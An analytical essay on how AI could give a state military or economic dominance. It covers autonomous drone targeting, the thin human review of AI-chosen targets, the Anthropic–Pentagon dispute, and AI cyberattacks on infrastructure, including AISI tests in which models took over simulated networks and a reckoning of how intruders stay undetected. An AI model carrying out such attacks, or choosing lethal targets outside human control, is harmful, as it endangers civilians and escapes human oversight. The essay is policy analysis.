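Governments are much more willing to give AI control of drones than of nuclear missiles, because a single drone is cheap and can do only limited harm. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. People steer most of those drones by remote control, so the estimate shows how important drones have become but is little evidence of what AI contributes.

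### From search to strike

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Software has automated some of these steps much more fully than others.

| Step | What has to happen | Usual practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sensors scan an area | Software flags possible targets in images and video |
| Identification | Someone works out what the object is | Software suggests an answer and a person checks it |
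| Tracking | A sensor follows the target as it moves | Software does most of the work |
| Decision | The attacker picks the target and permits the strike | A person decides, except with a few systems |
| Final approach | The drone reaches the target | A pilot steers most drones, and software steers some |
| Assessment | The attacker checks the damage | People watch video, often from a second drone |

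Machines make the decision to fire mainly when people have no time to make it. The Spokesman-Review gives the example of the Close-In Weapon System, a ship-based gun that shoots down missiles that may be only seconds away. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives at it without human approval. It therefore meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, although it can recognise only radars.

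Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that today's weapons are not fully autonomous, because people still take part at some stage. It cites a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. Some drones need people because their hardware is too weak, and others only because their software is set to require them. An army could change that setting overnight, so a rival could not tell by looking at a drone how independent it was.

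### Models inside drones and models in data centres

A small AI model inside a drone can recognise a vehicle, follow it and steer towards it. It keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link, but it can analyse very little of the battle. A large model in a data centre could plan for thousands of drones at once, but only while it is in contact with them. According to Transformer, drones in Ukraine often use a cheap onboard computer for split-second judgments and run other software in the cloud.

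Power and weight limit the computers a drone can carry. A small drone with a 150 watt-hour battery that uses 450 watts to fly would stay in the air for 20 minutes. A 10-watt computer would shorten the flight by less than half a minute. A data-centre chip that uses 700 watts would cut it to about eight minutes even if the chip weighed nothing, and the largest models need several such chips. Larger aircraft can carry more computing power, but they cost more and are easier to see.

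Delay limits how a large model in a data centre can be used to control a drone. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres during a two-second wait for an answer, which is too far if a truck is turning off the road ahead. The same delay hardly matters for deciding which valley to search next. It would therefore be sensible for the drone's onboard software to control the last few seconds of an attack while the model in the data centre handles the wider plan.

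Jamming can cut a drone off from the AI controlling it. The drone may then continue with its last orders, return home or crash, depending on its software. If it continues, it can't be warned that friendly troops have since entered the area. Drones can relay messages to one another so that a few working links serve many aircraft, but those transmissions may reveal the drones' positions.

A superintelligence would probably be much too large to fit inside a small drone. But developers train a drone's small model in a data centre and install only the finished model, so a superintelligence could still improve the drone by helping with the training.

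### What a superintelligence would add

Some of the benefit of coordination doesn't require superintelligence. If 100 drones each chose one of 100 vehicles at random, about 37 vehicles would escape attack, because some drones would pick the same targets. Ordinary software can assign each drone a different vehicle. A superintelligence would add judgment about which vehicles matter most, how the enemy will respond and when to hold drones back.

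AI could also redesign drones faster than human engineers. Suppose the enemy introduces a new form of camouflage every eight weeks, and each one cuts the share of drones that hit their targets from 60 to 20 per cent until a fix is found. If engineers take four weeks to find it, the average hit rate is 40 per cent. If AI takes two days, the average is about 59 per cent. Software fixes could come this quickly, but a fix that needed a new sensor would take longer because the sensor would have to be manufactured.

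Deception would help both sides. A superintelligence could stage a convincing attack on one town to draw the defenders' reserves away from another. Its opponents might fool a thousand drones running the same software with one good decoy, and could misdirect them all by deceiving the central planner with a false report.

It is unclear whether swarms of AI-powered drones would help conquerors or defenders more. Amodei has warned that they could form an unbeatable army or follow every civilian, The Spokesman-Review reports. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who now leads drone companies, imagines one layer of drones that watches and another that attacks. He told an interviewer that this would make it essentially impossible to invade a country by land, according to Transformer. If he is right, a weaker state could use the same technology to resist the first owner of superintelligence,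 unless that owner could destroy the weaker state's drones and drone factories.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Remote-controlled drones often fail. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera, did not reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served with a Ukrainian drone team, wrote the same year that 43 per cent of its flights hit the intended target. When he included missions the team had to refuse, for example because of the weather, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent.

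Software can help most at the end of the flight. A drone flying low towards its target often loses its radio link because hills or buildings block the signal or a jammer overpowers it. With automated guidance, the pilot marks a target before the link fails and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. Transformer describes one such drone, the AI-powered Bumblebee from Schmidt's companies, which can complete its attack after a person in Ukraine selects the target.

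Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven manually flown drones for each hit, or about 1.3 drones with autonomous navigation. Her estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial. Units may use the autonomous drones against easier targets, and developers have a reason to report good results.

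Transformer says that autonomous weapons are still less accurate than skilled people and have short battery life. This can be true even if Bondar is right, because software does better than a pilot whose screen has gone blank, but a good pilot with a clear picture can recognise a decoy or choose a weak point on a vehicle. Automated guidance also can't prevent a dead battery, an engine fault or a warhead that fails to explode.

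In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at several Russian air bases. Its security service said that some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes with the help of AI. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Some of the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons, so cheap drones had damaged part of Russia's nuclear force. But the bombers were in the open at known bases, so the attack is little evidence that drones could destroy hidden missile trucks or submarines.

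None of this evidence concerns a swarm that searches for many kinds of target and chooses among them without human input. The New York Times, as quoted in Transformer, reported that weapons with that combination of endurance, flexibility and judgment "have yet to appear".

### American and Chinese programmes

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023, promising thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but delivered only hundreds in that time. Its later plans are much larger. Its budget request for 2026 gave autonomous systems their own category for the first time, at $13.4 billion. For 2027 it requested more than $50 billion for one organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received about $225 million the year before. Congress decides how much of each request to fund.

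The Pentagon launched a $100 million prize this year for technology that lets people direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. SpaceX and Anthropic submitted proposals, according to Transformer.

The department has reorganised several times to buy drones faster. In July 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single office for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times quotes him saying that "superintelligence", cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread cheap precision weapons. He was using "superintelligence" in the administration's loose sense.

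The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that gives officials until 7 January 2027 to propose a commander. Officials want the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to help industry and the armed forces build large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons and win "the cost exchange" with the enemy.

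President Trump can create the command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with less power to buy weapons. In October, without waiting for either plan, the Army's acting secretary ordered it to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and long-range weapons, so that units start receiving them by the 2028 financial year.

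Oversight has not grown at the same pace. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent them all, and some were at an early stage.

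China is developing similar weapons, but outsiders mostly see demonstrations. In 2020 a Chinese state-owned company showed a truck that could launch 48 small attack drones. State television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones, which could coordinate among themselves. In 2025 Reuters found Chinese military tenders and patents for drones that recognise targets and work together with little human help. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

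Nobody outside China can tell from this evidence how well Chinese drone swarms would work against jamming and a determined enemy. China's manufacturing strength is better established. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so China could probably replace losses faster than the United States can today. An American lead in large AI models might not make up for that advantage in a long war.

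### Twenty seconds per target

One person could approve every target in a small attack, but would find this difficult with a large swarm. If each decision takes 20 seconds, one reviewer needs about 5.6 hours for 1,000 targets, and twenty reviewers need about 17 minutes. To finish within two minutes, before the targets move, the army would need 167 reviewers working at once.

Such quick reviews may already have happened. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. Other officers told the magazine about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military disputed the report and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

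With that error rate, 1,000 proposals would include 100 mistakes. If reviewers spent 20 seconds on each proposal and caught half of the mistakes, 50 mistaken attacks would still go ahead. More reviewers would finish sooner, but they would still have too little time for each one to look for other evidence.

The rules determine what happens to targets that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the twenty reviewers have only five minutes, which is enough for 300 targets. Drones that need approval would leave the other 700 alone, while drones that may attack unless somebody objects would attack all 700.

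American targeting doctrine now anticipates a move from the first rule towards the second. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice.

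### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and counts a drone as semi-autonomous if the drone attacks only targets a person has selected. The Bumblebee would therefore be semi-autonomous when it finishes an attack on a target its pilot has marked.

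The directive doesn't ban either kind, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before soldiers receive it. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

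Human judgment can come well before the strike. A commander might send drones to attack any tank inside a ten-kilometre square during the next hour and let the drones choose which tanks to hit. The commander's control then depends on what else is in the square and how much can change in an hour. Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, told The Spokesman-Review that humans remain responsible even though the last point of human responsibility changes.

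On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for annual reviews to keep up with AI, and says the update should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, at a time when nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is.

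A directive is an internal policy, so an administration can change it without a vote in Congress. Some senators want to set limits by law. The Spokesman-Review reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest limits proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. The committee's bill would direct the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force.

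### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Private companies build the most capable models, so a government also has to agree with them on how it may use AI in weapons. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its model, Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which the company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

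Transformer reports that Amodei said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable, but argued that current models were not good enough. The article compares the weapons with self-driving cars, which work mostly in carefully mapped places after millions of miles of practice. Developers have no comparable record of how general-purpose models behave in battle.

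Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying in February that the department did not want AI weapons that "operate without human involvement". The department still refused to let a supplier restrict lawful uses. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that a company may decline the government's business, but that commanders can't plan reliably if a vendor keeps control over how they use an essential system. The Pentagon and the supplier therefore disagreed less about which weapons to use now than about who would decide when AI was ready.

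On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. It also barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break in February. One stated limit was that OpenAI's technology would not direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would enforce this by keeping its models in the cloud and off devices such as drones, since a weapon that depends on a distant data centre can lose its connection. The company also promised human control wherever law, regulation or department policy required it.

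Critics told reporters that this protection was weak. According to Transformer, Anthropic rejected the distinction between cloud and drone because networks can connect battlefield drones to large models in data centres. A cloud model could choose the targets and leave only the final approach to the drone. A source familiar with the negotiations said OpenAI's monitoring software could not confirm that a person had reviewed an attack. The promise of human control also depends on existing rules, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike. Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI would not make the Pentagon's operational decisions. In July OpenAI published principles against supporting systems that use force without "appropriate levels of human authorization", according to The Spokesman-Review.

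Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company at an early stage. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the appeals judges, who weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI during a war.

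Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin held that the first law covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary and did not apply to a company that enforced limits in its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make an example of it.

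On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that manipulation included training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after installation. The court still considered it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

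On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

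The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are much broader than the two in Anthropic's court filing. Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war, although it had reportedly used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

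Future suppliers may have less bargaining power. The June memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A company could still refuse to sell, but the Pentagon could then buy a rival's model if it was nearly as good.

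## Using AI to damage a rival economy

A government could also weaken a rival by sabotaging its economy rather than attacking its armed forces. This may not require new weapons factories, because the attacker can use software against machines the rival already depends on. States have done this for years with human hackers, but people dispute whether AI could make it powerful enough to subdue a country.

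### Four ways to cause economic loss

An attack on infrastructure interrupts something other businesses need, such as electricity, water or transport. A factory without power produces nothing, and its customers may run short of parts a few days later. A rough formula for the loss is:

lost output = normal output × share interrupted × length of interruption − output made up later

Suppose a region produces $1 billion a day and an attack interrupts 40 per cent of that for three days. The region loses $1.2 billion of output, or $600 million if factories later make up half of it. Broken equipment and spoiled goods add to the loss. Halving the repair time saves as much as halving the number of businesses affected.

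Financial manipulation damages an economy by undermining trust. If banks could not tell which account balances were correct, they might stop paying one another and stop lending to healthy businesses. False news can also move prices, but usually only until someone checks it. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion but recovered within minutes. Theft, by contrast, mainly enriches the thief. The FBI blames North Korea for a record $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. A theft of that size could pay for many weapons without seriously weakening any one rival's economy.

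Covert harm to industry and research makes a rival's work slightly worse without stopping it. If tampering lowers the share of a factory's chips that work from 90 to 85 per cent, the factory loses about one-eighteenth of its usable output, and its engineers may spend months looking for a mistake of their own. The loss grows as long as nobody suspects an attack, so the attacker has to keep the damage small enough to look like bad luck. The secret sabotage of AI training runs envisaged under MAIM would also be of this kind.

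Open pressure differs from sabotage in that a government applies it publicly and usually defends it as lawful. It might refuse to sell AI chips, cut off a rival's access to AI services or help its own companies outproduce the rival's. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips may come to define a nation's power, because AI agents that can do skilled work turn capital into labour. Losing access to chips would then be like losing part of the workforce.

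Pruet and colleagues leave open whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. They roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI processors, which can generate several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They add that output on this scale has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power. A ban on chips would therefore do much less damage today than it would to a country that had handed most of its work to AI.

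### What Stuxnet, NotPetya and sanctions achieved

Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of covert industrial sabotage. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges but replaced them within months and went on enriching. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

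Stuxnet spread beyond its makers' control to tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz, but it did little harm there because they had designed it to damage only one arrangement of equipment. Designing such a precise attack requires detailed knowledge of the target, which a superintelligence might gather faster than human spies. Sanam Vakil of the research institute Chatham House told The Irish Times for *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) that Iran had learned from the cyberattacks it suffered, above all from Stuxnet.

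NotPetya did far more economic damage, but the attackers had much less control over it. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released it through accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it erased data on computers around the world. It disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, roughly what the world economy produced in an hour, but published no detailed accounts.

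Maersk lost up to $300 million to the NotPetya malware, but its staff kept many ships moving with manual workarounds while they reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Ukraine was the intended victim, but its economy still grew by more than 2 per cent that year. NotPetya shows that malware can cross borders within hours, and that companies can recover from a very destructive attack when their buildings and machinery are intact.

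Sanctions on Russia are an example of open economic pressure sustained over years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and banned many exports, including advanced chips. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by less than 2 per cent, and grew again in 2023 as the government spent heavily on the war.

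Sanctions are easier to control than malware, because a government can choose which goods to ban and lift the ban later. But Russia had time to find other suppliers and sold more oil to China and India. The break with Russia also raised European gas prices to record levels. Sanctions made Russia poorer than it would otherwise have been, but they did not make it end the war.

### The access that states already have

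States have broken into rivals' infrastructure long before any war. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that hackers working for China had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. Many of the targets had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption in a crisis. China denied the accusation.

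In December 2025 somebody used such access to attack Poland's energy sector during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, compares the attacks to arson. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the grid but kept generating electricity. Even if all of them had stopped, the grid would have stayed stable.

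The same attackers tried to erase data at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. They had stolen the passwords of powerful accounts, and there had been signs of intruders for months, but security software detected and blocked the malware. Investigators took more than three months to analyse the attack on a third target, a smaller plant serving 50,000 residents, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had extensive access and clearly wanted to do harm, but they did not cut off anyone's electricity.

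American agencies have also found intruders linked to Iran in industrial controllers used by water, energy and local government organisations. Their joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), says a few of these intrusions disrupted operations and cost the victims money. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* reports that a coordinated attack in August hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, and that a British power plant went offline for several days the same month.

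The clearest recent case of economic sabotage happened in France on 11 October 2026, when hackers turned up the temperature in commercial refrigerators overnight. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that they reached about 700 sites, from supermarkets to butchers' shops, as well as several small hydroelectric plants. At least 15 fires broke out, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*, and a supermarket owner estimated that the national cost could reach tens of millions of euros. Experts thought the attack was easy because some of the equipment was obsolete.

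Damage of €50 million would equal about nine minutes of French economic output. The attack frightened people far more than it hurt the economy. But it suggests how much damage a state could do if AI let it run thousands of such easy attacks at once.

### What AI has done in tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One imitates a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

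AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May. Luck could explain some of the increase, since there were only ten attempts each time. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, which no model had solved before. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so it is more relevant to power stations and factories. The April version got stuck in the range's office computers before it reached the industrial equipment.

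AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

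AISI next spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to complete, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher.

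GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a government could try to break into 1,000 similar networks for $168,000, much less than it would pay human experts for the same work.

Models have improved against real products too. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that involved attacking current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks and 30 per cent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

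### How a test range differs from an economy

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. Help Net Security notes that automatic protection was running but no security staff were watching, one important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, so an ordinary customer could not simply ask for the same attack.

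However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the range may have been more secure than many real company networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

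An economy also has thousands of networks with different equipment, and staff can unplug machines, switch to manual control or work on paper. In Zero Energy the models only had to gain administrator control of one group of computers. They did not have to shut anything down or prevent people from restarting it. The attackers at the Polish heating plant also had privileged accounts, but the plant's security software still blocked them at the final stage.

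Attackers have begun to use AI, mostly to do familiar things faster. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 30 November that it had dealt with numerous AI-run attacks on government and critical infrastructure. The agency says the tools add speed and scale but no new techniques, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft has found several Chinese and North Korean state groups using one such tool, ARTEX. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

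Britain's experience is similar. The NCSC's latest annual review covers 337 incidents that needed its support, 80 of them nationally significant. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure in the next two years, probably by hostile states, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. But techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because the attack on French refrigerators needed nothing new either.

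### Could a cyberweapon subdue a country?

pimpale includes cyberweapons among the routes that might be enough by themselves for a decisive strategic advantage, and notes that they need no special materials, only a computer.

An attack on all of a country's critical infrastructure at once, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, would have more room for error than an attack on its nuclear submarines, where missing five could mean losing the attacker's own cities. Disabling 45 of the country's 50 power companies would still cause a disaster. A long blackout would also stop water pumps, fuel deliveries and the telephones that repair crews rely on, and many people could die if it lasted for weeks.

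The attacker would have to prepare in secret, however. Suppose it had to hide inside 200 networks for a year, and each intrusion had a one-in-1,000 chance of discovery each month. The chance that all 200 would go undiscovered is about 9 per cent. One discovery might not ruin the plan, but it would give defenders something to search for in other networks. A superintelligence could reduce this risk by breaking into all the networks in the final few days, if it could work that fast without setting off alarms.

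#### Repair

Even a nationwide blackout can be short. In April 2025 a fault cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and engineers restored nearly all of it within a day. Spain's main employers' association estimated the country's loss at €1.6 billion, about 0.1 per cent of a year's output. An attacker would try to make recovery harder, for example by physically damaging equipment. Some large grid equipment takes two years or more to replace, so a state with few spares could be without full power for much longer.

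A superintelligence might also attack again as soon as engineers had repaired the first damage. The share of time that a system works would then be:

time between repair and the next attack ÷ (time between repair and the next attack + repair time)

If a power company works for 20 days between attacks and needs five days for each repair, it operates 80 per cent of the time. If AI-assisted attacks cut the working period to two days, the figure falls to 29 per cent. If the defender's own AI then cuts the repair time to half a day, the figure returns to 80 per cent. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up attacks more than repairs. Software repairs could become very fast, but repairing broken machinery would still require parts and people.

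#### AI for defence

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Two British pilot schemes have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In a two-week trial on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI found several real faults, including one that could have let an intruder impersonate other users.

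Industrial equipment is harder to protect. Operators often can't shut down a water plant to update its controllers, Montana Public Radio reports, and suppliers may require remote access over the internet. The NCSC expects well-funded organisations to benefit most from defensive AI, while those with old technology fall behind. An attacker trying to damage the economy could target the weaker organisations, provided enough of the economy depended on them.

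The defender's AI also has to be nearly as good as the attacker's. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, got as far on the 32-step range as an American model released less than seven months earlier. If gaps stay that short, defenders will soon have tools like the attacker's, but so will terrorists and criminals. A state with the only superintelligence could face defenders with nothing comparable, and current tests can't show how that would turn out.

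#### Attribution

Working out who was responsible for an attack can take weeks. France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards 29 days after the refrigerator attack, citing the computers the hackers had used, similarities to earlier attacks and traces of Farsi. Iran called the accusation baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). After the attacks in Poland, security researchers disagreed about which Russian intelligence service was to blame. AI could make attackers harder to identify if many groups use the same tools, because their attacks will look more alike.

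Anonymity is useful for minor sabotage, but an attacker that wants to make a country surrender territory or change its government has to identify itself, state its demands and show that it can continue. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can threaten to use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. Many cyberweapons are covert in this sense, because demonstrating one would make the threat believable but also show the victim which weaknesses to fix. A superintelligence that could keep finding new weaknesses would largely avoid this problem.

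#### Retaliation

France responded to the October attack by summoning Iran's ambassador, seeking arrest warrants and threatening further European sanctions. A government that had lost its power grid and thousands of citizens would probably respond much more violently. A government with nuclear weapons would still have them after such an attack and might use them, as American generals have hinted.

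A comprehensive cyberweapon could still be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. That country could retaliate with its own hackers, but the leader in AI would probably have better defences.

### Dependence on the victim's trade

An attacker may also need the economy it wants to damage. The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024. If an American attack stopped Chinese factories, many American companies would run out of parts, and China would buy fewer American crops and aircraft. Each country has already openly used the other's dependence to apply pressure. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and weapons, while the United States limited sales of advanced chips to China. Both loosened some of these limits under a truce that autumn.

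The historian Nicholas Lambert argues that before the First World War, the British navy planned to collapse the German economy quickly by using Britain's control of shipping, finance and telegraph cables. In his account, the government retreated within weeks of the war's start because the plan was also hurting British business and neutral countries, above all the United States. Other historians doubt that the government ever adopted so ambitious a plan. In either case, extensive trade between Britain and Germany had not prevented the war.

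Trade does less to restrain a government that cares only about being stronger than its rival than one that cares about its own country's living standards. Suppose an attack would cut the victim's output by 5 per cent and the attacker's by 1.5 per cent through lost trade. The attacker's country would be poorer, but its government might still see a gain if it cared only about its relative position.

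Countries that trade little with a rival have less to lose by sabotaging its economy. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The Irish Times that Iran had clearly signalled it would disrupt the global economy if the world shut it out. Sanctions can therefore weaken a rival but remove one of its reasons not to commit sabotage.

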